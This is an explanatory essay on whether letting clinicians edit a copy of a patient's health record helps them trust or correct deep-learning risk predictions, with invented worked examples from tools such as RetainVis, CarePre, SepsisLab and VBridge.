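# Letting clinicians edit a patient's record to test a deep-learning risk model: does it help them trust or correct predictions?

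## Risk models that read a patient's record, and what it means to edit one

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. It usually holds demographic facts, clinical information, questionnaire answers, laboratory tests and vital signs (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022, *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*). Most entries are dated, so software can arrange them as a sequence of events. A risk model takes that sequence and returns the probability of a future outcome, such as the patient entering hospital with heart failure within a year. A few research tools, including RetainVis and the system described in *CarePre* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2018), let a physician change a copy of the record and see how the probability changes. Their designers hope this will help physicians learn when to believe a prediction and when to overrule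 it.

Whether editing a record helps clinicians trust or correct a model's predictions depends partly on how key terms are defined. Writers use "counterfactual", "trust" and "correct" in several senses each, and often cite a finding about one sense as if it applied to another.

### From chart to number

Delphi-2M is a fairly simple example of a model that uses patient records. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) represented each person's history as a list of diagnosis codes, each paired with an age, and added sex, body mass, and smoking and drinking habits. They trained the model on 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large volunteer cohort. Given a history, the model computes a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death. Its inputs don't include prescriptions, so a physician can't test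 how a drug affects its predictions.

Newer models take in much more. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Epic Systems, whose data set covers more than 300 million patients. The model's vocabulary has 14,704 symbols. Low-dose aspirin becomes three symbols, with more for route, dose and frequency. A numeric blood test becomes a symbol for the test and another for which of 30 ranges the value falls in. To predict death, the model generates 60 possible continuations of the chart. The predicted probability is the share of completed continuations in which the patient dies within the chosen period. The developers want other researchers to check whether these probabilities remain accurate at individual sites and whether the predictions help in practice.

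The field has moved from recurrent networks, which process events one at a time and update a running summary, to transformers, which relate events to one another. *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* (2026) traces this change. For editing, the difference matters less than the fact that both designs take a list of events and return a number, and will do so for almost any list a user enters.

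Physicians often see only the number a risk model produces. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors in two Brisbane hospitals about an early warning score that turns vital signs into points. Nurses complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores. Clinicians also said that a single odd reading, such as a high respiratory rate, could set off a needless alert. A junior doctor wanted to change the part that was of no concern and see the score update, which is close to asking for an editing tool.

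That was a points score, simple enough to work out by hand. Delphi-2M has about 2.2 million parameters and Epic's model about 4.3 billion, and no physician can trace a prediction through either. In *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, clinicians said that seeing how a tool generates its risk scores was critical for trust, and informaticians worried that "black box" models lower clinicians' confidence.

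### One edit, from start to finish

Take an invented patient, Mr Hale, who is 71. His record is short, and the model predicts his risk of a hospital admission for heart failure within a year. (The risks are invented too.)

| Date | Event | Original record | Edited copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | present | present |
| March 2018 | Drug: metformin | present | present |
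| September 2023 | Diagnosis: high blood pressure | present | present |
| September 2023 | Drug: amlodipine | present | present |
| November 2025 | Diagnosis: swollen ankles | present | present |
| November 2025 | Drug: furosemide | present | removed |
| | **Predicted risk** | **31%** | **18%** |

His physician thinks 31% looks high. She knows that a colleague prescribed furosemide, which drains fluid, for ankle swelling, a common side effect of his blood pressure drug, amlodipine. The model has no entry for that reason. Because furosemide is also a standard drug for heart failure, she suspects that the prescription is raising the predicted risk. When she removes it, the tool deletes the row from a copy of the record, runs the same model on the remaining five events and displays 18%. The hospital's own chart still lists furosemide, and the model's parameters have not changed.

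She now knows that, with the other five events in place, the furosemide entry changes this model's output by 13 percentage points. Given what she knows about the ankles, this is a decent reason to treat 31% as too high.

She cannot tell from this edit whether 18% is the right figure. The edited copy describes a man with swollen ankles and no treatment for them, and the edit does not test how accurate the model is for such patients. The 13-point change also depends on what else is in the record, because a deep network's response to one event depends on the others. If she had deleted amlodipine first, deleting furosemide might have changed the risk by 5 points or by 20.

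Jin and colleagues' tool lets a user remove an event, add one, change the order of events or change the time between them. They intended physicians to remove a past event to see how much the prediction depends on it, or to add a possible treatment at the end of the record to see what the model forecasts. Removing an event tests the model, but adding a treatment seems to show what would happen to the patient, and most of the problems arise from this second use.

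### Three things called a counterfactual

Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue and whose "then" part describes the potential outcome. Mr Hale's physician made one when she deleted the furosemide from his record, $x$. An edit is a counterfactual of this kind, in which a person chooses the altered record $x'$ (the "if") and the model $f$ computes the prediction $f(x')$ (the "then").

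A counterfactual explanation works in the opposite direction. Someone chooses a target prediction, say a risk below 20%, and an algorithm searches for the altered record closest to $x$ that satisfies $f(x') < 0.20$. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea with the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. For Mr Hale, the algorithm might return "no furosemide". It might equally return "no swollen ankles", if that deletion also brings the risk below 20%. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) discusses such ties under the name "Rashomon effect" but does not settle how to handle them.

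The causal claim, by contrast, is about whether Mr Hale would have stayed out of hospital if nobody had prescribed furosemide. Testing it would mean comparing his outcomes with and without the drug, and nobody can observe both. Researchers in causal inference therefore estimate averages over groups, which requires assumptions about how the data arose. A risk model has no such assumptions. It has learned which events tend to occur together. Because sicker patients are the ones who get a treatment (confounding by indication), a drug that lowers a patient's real risk can raise the predicted risk.

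People easily confuse these senses because an edit looks like a causal question, with the user changing the record and seeing what follows. But like a counterfactual explanation, an edit shows only how the model's prediction changes, and nothing has happened to any patient. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), counterfactual explanations are always truthful about the model because they use its actual predictions. The same is true of edits, but they may reveal nothing beyond the model. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The trust would indeed vanish if the birthday were different, but that doesn't tell us who is trustworthy.

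Delphi-2M's training data came from several sources, and many participants had no hospital records. Shmatko and colleagues found that the model predicts septicaemia, a blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data as for people without. Some of that difference may reflect real illness, but they think some is an artefact of how the Biobank assembled its records. Deleting a man's only hospital entry would probably lower his predicted rate of septicaemia, but the drop may have more to do with how the records were assembled than with his risk of infection. Shmatko and colleagues caution against reading the model's patterns as causes that a doctor could act on.

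Clinicians interviewed by Blythe and colleagues expressed interest in models that give insight into what is causing a patient to get worse, but the researchers pointed out that most risk models cannot do this.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. By their definitions, a physician trusts a model if she expects it to help her when the outcome is uncertain, and she relies on it to the extent that it changes what she does. Researchers measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing decisions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a physician may distrust a score but follow it because hospital rules require her to.

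*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two ways reliance can go wrong, which are accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice.

| | Physician accepts the output | Physician rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Calibrated trust is trust that is high where the model tends to be right and low where it tends to be wrong. (Statisticians also call a model "calibrated" when, say, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. That is a property of the model and has nothing to do with anyone's attitude.)

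Two wrinkles in the table matter for risk models. A probability is rarely right or wrong about one person: if Mr Hale stays well, 31% was not thereby a mistake. Studies get round this by turning the risk into a recommendation, such as "refer above 20%", or by asking whether the model or the clinician came closer to the truth, as Nicolson and colleagues did. The other wrinkle is that a physician who accepts a right output may have reached the same answer unaided, in which case she did not rely on anything. For that reason 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took a decision from each participant before showing the advice and another one after. (Also 20 of the 22 tested novices, so most of this evidence does not come from experts at work.)

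A physician who trusts a model more can make worse decisions. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80. A physician accepts 70 of the 80 right outputs and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice produces a right decision, so she makes 70 + 15 = 85 correct decisions, 5 more than the model. With a more persuasive interface, she accepts 76 of the right outputs and 16 of the wrong ones. Her overall acceptance rises from 75 to 92 in 100, which a trust questionnaire might well record as a success, but her correct decisions fall to 76 + 4 = 80, the same as the model alone. If the new interface had increased her acceptance of only the right outputs, she would have made 76 + 15 = 91 correct decisions.

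*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five reported that explanations raised clinicians' trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower it. In one of the ten, clinicians were more willing to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot the incorrect ones.

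Clinicians can also lose accuracy by departing from a model that is much better than they are. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with the model's predictions. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so these clinicians would have done better to copy it every time. They had no training in judging age by eye, however, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about ordinary practice. Adding explanations reduced the clinicians' average error to 14.3 days, but a change that small could easily be due to chance in a group of ten, and some participants got worse. Confidence still rose slightly, so measuring it alone would have suggested a benefit. Trust and reliance showed no significant change.

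### Three ways to correct a prediction

Mr Hale's physician can "correct" his 31% in three ways, and they have quite different consequences.

The clinician can overrule the prediction by judging the risk to be lower, writing down her reasons and not referring the patient. This changes neither the record nor the model, so the model will also overestimate the risk for the next patient who has swollen ankles and takes amlodipine and furosemide.

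She can correct the actual chart if it contains an error. If the pharmacy had entered another patient's furosemide under Mr Hale's name, deleting it would fix the chart, and 18% would be the model's prediction from his correct record. But Mr Hale does take furosemide, so deleting it from his chart would make the chart wrong. She deleted it only from a copy, to see how the model's prediction would change.

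Alternatively, somebody can change the model so that furosemide counts for less when amlodipine explains the swelling. Changing a model in response to a user's feedback is called model steering. It alters the predictions for every patient whose record resembles Mr Hale's, including those whose ankles are swollen because of heart failure. A physician who is right about Mr Hale could therefore make the predictions for those patients less accurate.

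Designers of editing tools argue that a physician who can change a record and see how the predicted risk changes will learn what the prediction is based on, and so when to follow it and when to overrule it. Critics concerned with causation respond that editing misleads her, because when she adds or removes a treatment, she mistakes the change in predicted risk for the treatment's effect on the patient. Others share the designers' aim but doubt the method. They would rather show a busy physician an explanation, such as a list of scores for how much each event raised or lowered the prediction, than leave her to search for an informative edit herself.

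## How the editing tools compute a new risk

When Mr Hale's physician deleted furosemide from the copy of his record, the predicted risk fell from 31% to 18%. RetainVis and CarePre, the tool that Jin and colleagues built, also display a score for how much each event raised or lowered the prediction. Furosemide's score often won't match that 13-point fall, though a physician could reasonably expect it to. The difference comes from the arithmetic inside the model.

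### From visits to a probability

Both tools run on descendants of the same recurrent network. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, set out to match the accuracy of other recurrent networks while letting a reader trace each prediction back to particular visits and particular codes (a code is the record's label for an event, such as one drug or one diagnosis). They tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients over eight years. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *RetainVis*, then modified it into RetainEX, the model behind their editing tool. The calculation goes like this:

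1. Each visit $t$ becomes a list of zeros and ones, $x_t$, with one position for every code in the vocabulary. Kwon and colleagues kept 1,400 codes, so a visit with swollen ankles and furosemide has two ones and 1,398 zeros.
2. An embedding matrix, $W_{emb}$, holds a short column of numbers for each code, which the model learns in training. Adding up the columns of the codes present gives a vector for the visit, $v_t$.
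3. A recurrent network takes the visit vectors in order and returns one raw number per visit. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, converts these into attention weights, $\alpha_t$. A visit with $\alpha_t = 0.8$ gets 80% of the weight.
4. A second recurrent network returns a whole list of numbers for each visit, $\beta_t$, as long as the visit vector. These scale each entry of the vector up or down, so two codes in the same visit can count differently.
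5. The model multiplies each visit vector by its two sets of weights and adds up the visits: $o = \sum_t \alpha_t (\beta_t \odot v_t)$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.
6. A last list of learned weights, $w_{out}$, turns $o$ into a single total, $s = w_{out} \cdot o$, and the predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a negative total gives less.

The unusual part is step 5. An ordinary recurrent network predicts from its running summary, in which every past event is mixed up with every other. RETAIN uses its two networks only to set the weights, and then predicts from a weighted sum of the codes themselves. A sum can be split into its parts. The contribution score of code $c$ at visit $t$ is

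$$s(t,c) = \alpha_t \, w_{out} \cdot (W_{emb}[:,c] \odot \beta_t),$$

where $W_{emb}[:,c]$ is that code's column in the embedding matrix. Suppose the columns have only two numbers each, furosemide's is (2.0, 1.0), $\beta_t$ is (0.5, 0.25) and $w_{out}$ is (1.0, 2.0). Multiplying the first two lists gives (1.0, 0.25), and applying $w_{out}$ gives 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the visit's attention weight is 0.8, furosemide's contribution score is 1.2.

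In RetainEX, the contribution scores of all the codes in the record add up to exactly $s$. The scores are not percentage points, so subtracting the same score can change the risk by different amounts. Subtracting 1.2 from a total of −0.8 lowers the risk from 31% to 12%, but subtracting it from a total of 3 lowers the risk only from 95% to 86%.

Kwon and colleagues made three changes to the original design. First, RetainEX's networks run in both directions, while RETAIN's run only backwards from the latest visit. Second, RetainEX has two embedding matrices, one for the attention networks and one for the final sum (the latter is the $W_{emb}$ in the contribution score). Third, it takes account of the time between visits. For a gap of $\Delta t$ days, the model receives three numbers: $\Delta t$, $1/\Delta t$, and $1/\log(e + \Delta t)$. A gap of 60 days becomes 60, 0.017 and 0.24, and a gap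 of 7 days becomes 7, 0.14 and 0.44. With all three, the model can learn how much a short gap matters.

### What each edit changes

The Patient Editor window in RetainVis shows a patient's visits from left to right, with each visit's codes listed underneath. The user can add or remove codes, or drag a visit to a different date. Removing a code changes a single 1 in $x_t$ to a 0, and adding one does the reverse. The program then reruns the model on the whole record and draws the new risks and contribution scores over the old ones.

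RetainVis shows risk as a line, with one prediction per visit based on the record up to that visit. Deleting an event from an early visit can therefore change every later prediction.

Moving a visit, unlike deleting a code, changes the risk only through the attention weights, because the three time values go only to the attention networks. Every code's column in the final sum stays the same. The new date changes both the gap before the visit and the gap after it, unless the visit comes first or last. A user who drags one visit by a month may see every event's contribution score change, even though no event was removed.

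The Patient Editor also has a control for requesting higher contribution scores for chosen codes. Using it retrains part of the model, so it is model steering. In Kwon and colleagues' worked case, a fictional analyst deletes some events, moves others closer together and retrains the model before looking at the new risk, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from the edits.

Jin and colleagues report that CarePre updates its predictions in real time when a user adds, removes, reorders or re-times an event. A cardiologist who tried the tool moved all of a patient's insulin events to the end of the record to imitate a delay in diabetes treatment. CarePre stores time as the gap between each event and the moment of prediction, so lengthening one gap pushes every earlier event further into the past.

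CarePre keeps track of what the user has tried better than RetainVis does. She can save any edited record with its prediction, and the tool lines up the saved versions one above another, with the edits marked in orange. RetainVis lets her edit the record in the view where she reads it, but she then loses the original version. Saved versions matter because one edit shows only one difference in the prediction. A physician who wants to know whether furosemide affects the prediction less when amlodipine is present needs four versions of the record: with both drugs, with each alone, and with neither.

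CarePre also predicts several diseases at once, which makes the effect of an edit easy to misread. Jin and colleagues describe its last step as a softmax across the possible diagnoses, so the probabilities must add up to one. An edit that lowers the probability of heart failure therefore has to raise the probability of at least one other diagnosis. Part of a fall in one disease's probability may reflect a rise in another's.

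### What the models learned from

Kwon and colleagues trained RetainEX on Korean health insurance records. They matched each person whose first heart failure diagnosis came in the second half of a year with ten others of the same sex, in the same age group and with a similar number of visits, for a total of 63,030 patients. The model used the first six months of visits to predict who would get the diagnosis. It reached an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.905 for the original RETAIN. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the time values, RetainEX scored 0.946, so most of the gain came from the other changes.

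Jin and colleagues trained CarePre's model on data from 46,521 patients in MIMIC, a public database of American hospital records. In a test on five common heart and circulatory diseases, they report an AUC of 0.831, against 0.829 for five separate copies of RETAIN, with overlapping margins of error. Predicting several diseases together did not reduce accuracy, which is what they aimed to show.

These two figures are dated, and they can't be compared with each other because the patients and diseases differ. They are also weaker evidence about editing than they appear, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. One in eleven patients in the Korean data developed heart failure, far more than in an ordinary clinic, so RetainEX could rank patients almost perfectly and still display risks that are much too high for patients in such a clinic.

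Neither team measured accuracy on edited records. Kwon and colleagues excluded patients with fewer than five visits, and no patient in their data had more than six months of history. Mr Hale has three visits over nearly eight years, but RetainEX would still return a risk for his record or any edited version of it.

### Why deleting an event doesn't remove its score

Deleting a code from the record removes its column from the final sum. It also changes the input to the attention networks, which then compute new weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for everything that remains. The linear relationship that Kwon and colleagues describe between each input and the total $s$ therefore holds only while the weights are fixed.

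Suppose that the model behind Mr Hale's 31% is of this type and, to keep the sums short, that it gives his 2018 visit so little weight that we can ignore it and use only the other two. The model adds a constant of −3.0 to the total, because most people don't enter hospital with heart failure. CarePre's model has a constant like this, but RetainEX, as Kwon and colleagues describe it, doesn't. With the full record, the attention weights are 0.2 for the September 2023 visit and 0.8 for the November 2025 visit. The "strength" column gives each event's score before the model multiplies it by the visit's weight.

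| Event | Strength | Contribution score, full record | Contribution score, furosemide deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (2023) | 1.50 | 0.2 × 1.50 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 1.50 = 0.90 |
| Amlodipine (2023) | 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Swollen ankles (2025) | 0.75 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| Furosemide (2025) | 1.50 | 0.8 × 1.50 = 1.20 | none |
| Constant | | −3.00 | −3.00 |
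| **Total, $s$** | | **−0.80** | **−1.50** |
| **Predicted risk** | | **31%** | **18%** |

Furosemide's score is 1.20, but deleting the drug lowers the total, $s$, by only 0.70, and the tool displays a risk of 18%. Subtracting the full 1.20 would have lowered $s$ to −2.00 and the risk to 12%. The total falls by less because the deletion also changes the weights of the visits. Without furosemide, the November visit looks less like the visits that preceded heart failure in the training data, so the first network cuts its weight from 0.8 to 0.4. The weights must add up to one, so the 2023 visit's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This triples the score for high blood pressure, although nobody edited that entry.

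Deleting an item can even move the risk in the opposite direction from what its score suggests. Amlodipine has a small positive score, 0.10, which suggests that deleting it would lower the risk. But if the physician puts furosemide back and deletes amlodipine instead, and the 2023 visit's weight drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the contributions add up to 2.21 instead of 2.20 and the risk rises slightly.

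The example holds $\beta$ fixed to simplify the arithmetic. In a real model $\beta$ also changes, so the strengths in the first column of numbers would change too.

Neither figure is wrong. The contribution score divides one prediction among the events that went into it, using the weights from that run, while the edit compares two runs. A physician who wants to know what the model would have predicted if her colleague had never entered furosemide needs the edit. Subtracting the score from the 31% would give her 12%, which this model never predicts for any version of Mr Hale's record. If she wants to know which events contributed most to the 31%, the score is a fair guide, and quicker. Using one to check the other could mislead her, because a mismatch occurs just as readily when the prediction is sound and so doesn't show that the model has made a mistake about Mr Hale.

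How clinicians react to such a mismatch is less clear, because the nearest evidence comes from a study in which they didn't edit records. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each patient, two explanation methods each listed the three factors it ranked as contributing most to the same alert. In one case, the vital sign that later set off the alarm was at the top of the first method's list, but the second method omitted it. In the other case, both methods listed the sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

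The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much, as long as the alert itself was accurate. Three pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same decision in medicine. Most said they would treat any explanation as a prompt to examine the patient, but three said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

The clinicians' relaxed attitude was right in these cases, because Rahman and colleagues chose only correct predictions, to see whether a poor explanation would put clinicians off a good alert. But an editing tool is meant to help when the prediction may be wrong, and the interviews don't show whether a conflict between two explanations would then be a useful warning or noise. Clinicians also tended to prefer the explanation that fitted their own view of the patient, which is why one neonatal doctor favoured the second method. However, an explanation can match a doctor's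 reasoning perfectly and still be a poor description of what the model computed.

### Suggesting the edit: SepsisLab

RetainVis and CarePre leave users to decide which edits to try. With 1,400 codes and any number of dates, most possible edits are uninformative. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes SepsisLab, a prototype that suggests what to add to the record. It predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within four hours. Patients often reach the emergency room with no laboratory results. SepsisLab lists up to five missing tests, ranked by how much each would reduce the uncertainty in the prediction. When the clinician selects one or more, a red dashed line shows the expected risk and a shaded band shows how uncertain it would remain.

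The program ranks tests by simulation. It assumes that each missing value follows a bell curve and estimates the curve's centre and spread. It fills in the missing values at random many times and runs the model each time. The spread of the resulting risks is the current uncertainty, $U$. For each test $i$, it draws 500 possible results, repeats the simulation with each one, and averages the spreads to get $U_i$. The test with the largest reduction, $U - U_i$, ranks first. For example, if the risks now spread over 15 percentage points, and would spread over 6 with a lactate result and 11 with a white cell count, lactate ranks first.

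The uncertainty band deserves more attention than the line showing the estimated risk. Before a test result comes back, a consistent forecaster should not expect it to raise or lower the estimate on average, because a forecaster who expected a rise should already have raised the estimate. But the forecaster can expect the test to reduce the uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues checked the ranking on hospital records from MIMIC. Their model's AUC was 0.79 with every laboratory result hidden and 0.90 with all of them revealed. When the algorithm chose which results to reveal, the AUC reached 0.89 with only 9.6% of them. This is good evidence that the algorithm picks informative tests, at least for this model.

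SepsisLab users cannot edit the record as CarePre users can. They can add a test to a hypothetical record, but they cannot choose its result, or remove or re-date anything already there. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), a catalogue of interface designs, seems to get this wrong. Its example of "what-if analysis" is a system by Zhang and colleagues, apparently SepsisLab, and it describes users as setting the laboratory values themselves. Zhang and colleagues write that the program samples the values.

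The restriction helps because a physician who types in her own lactate value has to guess what is plausible, and may create a patient who could not exist. According to the same catalogue, measurements move together, so raising a patient's blood pressure while leaving the heart rate alone may be unrealistic. Clinicians can also check SepsisLab's hypothetical, unlike the deletion of Mr Hale's furosemide. If a clinician orders the test, the model runs again on the real record with the true result, and she can see whether the prediction became more stable, as SepsisLab had projected.

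Six clinicians tried the prototype on ten stored cases, and all responded well to the test suggestions. Two wanted the display to cover treatments too. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the clinicians' diagnoses improved.

### Choosing from a menu, or asking in words

Several newer systems resemble editing tools but don't let clinicians change a patient's recorded history. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), some of the interfaces let a clinician choose from a set of treatment plans, then show the risk for a patient who receives that plan and how often similar patients received it. AICare, the system in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), plots a patient's risk across past visits. Clinicians can hover over a point to see the values behind it, or lay the trend of one measurement, such as haemoglobin, over the risk line.

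The other recent direction is chatbots. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) describes a dashboard with a chatbot, which 30 health professionals, mostly nurses, tried online. The system suggests changes in the form of counterfactual explanations. An earlier system that it builds on proposed impossible changes, such as a different age, and unrealistic ones, such as cutting a patient's body mass index from 37 to 21. The new system filters out the impossible changes and breaks the unrealistic ones into a series of small steps. Participants asked the chatbot an average of about 17 questions each, but none of the study's tasks involved altering a patient's data and seeing the result.

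The chatbot in *Show Me How* (2025) lets a user propose a change in conversation, then gives the effect of that change on the predicted risk of cardiovascular disease. But it is for people without medical training, and it uses only a few current health measures, with no dated history.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compares an ordinary dashboard with a chat interface called the Explainability Assistant. Clinicians can make their own edits in both, and both predict heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. On the dashboard, a user changes a fact with a slider. In the chat, she asks what would happen if, say, the cholesterol were lower, and a language model translates her question into a command that reruns the predictor. The program displays the result through a fixed template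 without passing it to the language model, which therefore cannot misreport the number.

The Assistant can still misinterpret a question. The language model used in the study chose the right command with the right details for 87% of 343 test requests. Two other models sometimes ran the command on the first patient in the file, without telling the user, when she hadn't said which patient she meant. That error can't happen with a slider, but the Assistant prints each command it runs, so a user who knows to check can catch it.

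Five participants properly completed the comparison of the two interfaces. On each interface, one of the six tasks involved a hypothetical change. The participants saw strengths in both interfaces, and all three who gave interviews wanted a single tool that combined them. Five people are too few to show which interface leads to better answers.

The predictor also differs greatly from the models in RetainVis and CarePre. It is a decision tree, trained on 237 patients, that applies at most four yes-or-no tests to any one person. An edit can change the predicted risk only if it moves one of the tested values across a threshold. In RetainEX, deleting a single code can reweight every visit in the record. A clinician used to editing records with the decision tree could therefore badly misjudge how a model like RetainEX responds to edits.

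## The case that editing lets physicians judge a prediction

Editing the record can show Mr Hale's physician what a predicted risk of 31% is based on. Deleting furosemide lowers this model's prediction to 18%. Another model might also predict 31%, but mainly because of his diabetes and high blood pressure, and the same deletion might lower its prediction only to 30%. The physician couldn't tell these models apart by their original predictions. What the physician knows about his ankles is a good reason to doubt the first model's prediction, but almost no reason to doubt the second's.

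Jin and colleagues place CarePre among the methods that explain a prediction by changing the model's input and watching the result. Kwon and colleagues conclude that RetainVis helps users explore records, gain insights and generate hypotheses. Neither team argues for editing at length, but the case for it is stronger than these brief statements suggest.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* summarises one standard account of diagnosis, in which a clinician forms a few hypotheses and then looks for information that would confirm or rule out each one. Editing a patient's record lets her test a model's prediction in the same way. She probably can't say whether Mr Hale's true risk is 31% or 22%, but she knows a lot about which way the risk should move when the facts change, and roughly how far. She can therefore edit his record and check whether the prediction changes as she expects.

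The physician deletes amlodipine to test whether the model has learned that the drug can cause swollen ankles. If it has, she expects the predicted risk to rise clearly, because swelling is more worrying in a patient who doesn't take the drug. With the invented weights used for Mr Hale, the risk rises only from 31.0% to 31.2%, so the model seems to make almost no allowance for amlodipine as a cause of swelling. Neither the original prediction nor amlodipine's small positive contribution score would have revealed this fault, which probably affects other patients who take the drug and have swollen ankles.

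She also chose this test because she knows why her colleague prescribed furosemide. The record doesn't include that reason, so no algorithm could have used it. A program that searches for the closest altered record can't identify which entries are misleading.

### Tests that a faulty model can pass

Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. When a model responds as the physician expects, this supports the prediction only if a faulty model would probably have responded differently. Suppose she starts out 70% sure that a prediction rests on sound medical patterns. If she adds an earlier heart attack to the record and the risk rises, she has learned little, since nearly any model trained on hospital records would pass that test. The amlodipine test is harder. With invented pass rates, Bayes' rule gives these results:

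| Test | Sound model passes | Faulty model passes | How sure she should be after a pass | How sure she should be after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a heart attack | 90% | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| Delete amlodipine | 90% | 20% | 91% | 23% |

If the model passes the easy test, the physician's confidence that it is sound rises only from 70% to 72%, which is hardly worth the effort. To learn more, she has to choose an edit to which sound and faulty models would respond differently, and decide beforehand what would count as a failure. Even then, a pass doesn't show that the predicted level of risk is right, because a model that overstates every patient's risk can still change its prediction in the right direction after every edit.

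Good evidence for editing tools would therefore show physicians choosing hard tests and noticing when the model fails them.

### What clinicians asked for

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* lists "what-if analysis" among 12 recurring patterns in 43 papers on clinical interfaces. It also finds that the justifications for some patterns came mainly from designers rather than users, which is a reason to look at what clinicians wanted.

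Before building CarePre, Jin and colleagues interviewed two senior physicians, each with more than 15 years' experience. They then showed the physicians a prototype, which went through eight versions in two months. One physician said that past events could help show whether a prediction was trustworthy. The other sometimes distrusted machine predictions, especially those that contradicted their own judgement, and wanted to know the reasons for them. As far as the interviews show, the physicians wanted editing in order to simulate treatment. Both wanted to compare the likely outcomes of several treatment plans, but Jin and colleagues don't report either asking to remove past events as a check on the model.

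The clinicians consulted for *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the designers' argument. VBridge is a tool for examining predictions of complications after children's heart surgery. The six clinicians, from a Chinese children's hospital, had 17 years' experience on average. All six wanted to see the original records behind the figures the model used, and one said that finding them by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. Two of them, both chief physicians in cardiac intensive care, also wanted to change abnormal values to see how much these affected the prediction.

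The two chief physicians preferred to study the records and form their own view before looking at the model's prediction. This fits the designers' argument, because a physician who has already made her own prediction can more easily notice when the model's response is odd.

VBridge offers a narrow kind of edit, in which the user picks one value outside the normal range for comparable patients and the tool moves it just inside. For example, it shortens an unusually long operation time of 296 minutes to the longest time still within the range. The tool then displays the new prediction and the value's new contribution to it. Each edit changes one of the summary figures that VBridge's models use, such as the average pulse during surgery, whereas CarePre's users edit events.

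### Two predictions checked in VBridge

Cheng and colleagues describe a doctor with ten years' experience who examined a prediction that a two-month-old was at high risk of heart complications. The length of the operation and the time on the heart-lung machine contributed most to the prediction, as he had expected. When he moved each into the normal range, the prediction barely changed, so he concluded that other factors must also be important. Oxygen and lactate levels did have the effect he suspected. He thought a sudden drop in the child's pulse had probably caused the rise in lactate, and checked whether the model had given the drop weight. The display mostly highlighted a later period, when the child was on the machine, but he still judged the prediction trustworthy.

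He may have been right, since a long operation and a long time on the machine usually go together, and changing one leaves most of the same information in place. But he took the matches as confirmation and also accepted the mismatches, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the model.

The other clinician, one of the two chief physicians, began with the records of an 11-month-old and saw no strong sign of trouble. The model predicted a high risk of lung complications. Two blood measurements that she hadn't considered were among the largest contributions to this prediction. She had never used one of them, carboxyhaemoglobin, to judge the risk of complications. The other, the variation in the size of red blood cells, made her think of iron deficiency, which could make the child more prone to infection. She came to agree with the prediction and planned to study carboxyhaemoglobin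 further.

Cheng and colleagues don't report what happened to either child, so we can't tell whether the clinician who changed her mind learned from a correct prediction or over-relied on a wrong one and gave up a correct judgement. Both clinicians had also helped develop the tool. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians who see a prediction first and then look for support may fall into confirmation bias, and they planned to measure the accuracy of clinicians' decisions in later work.

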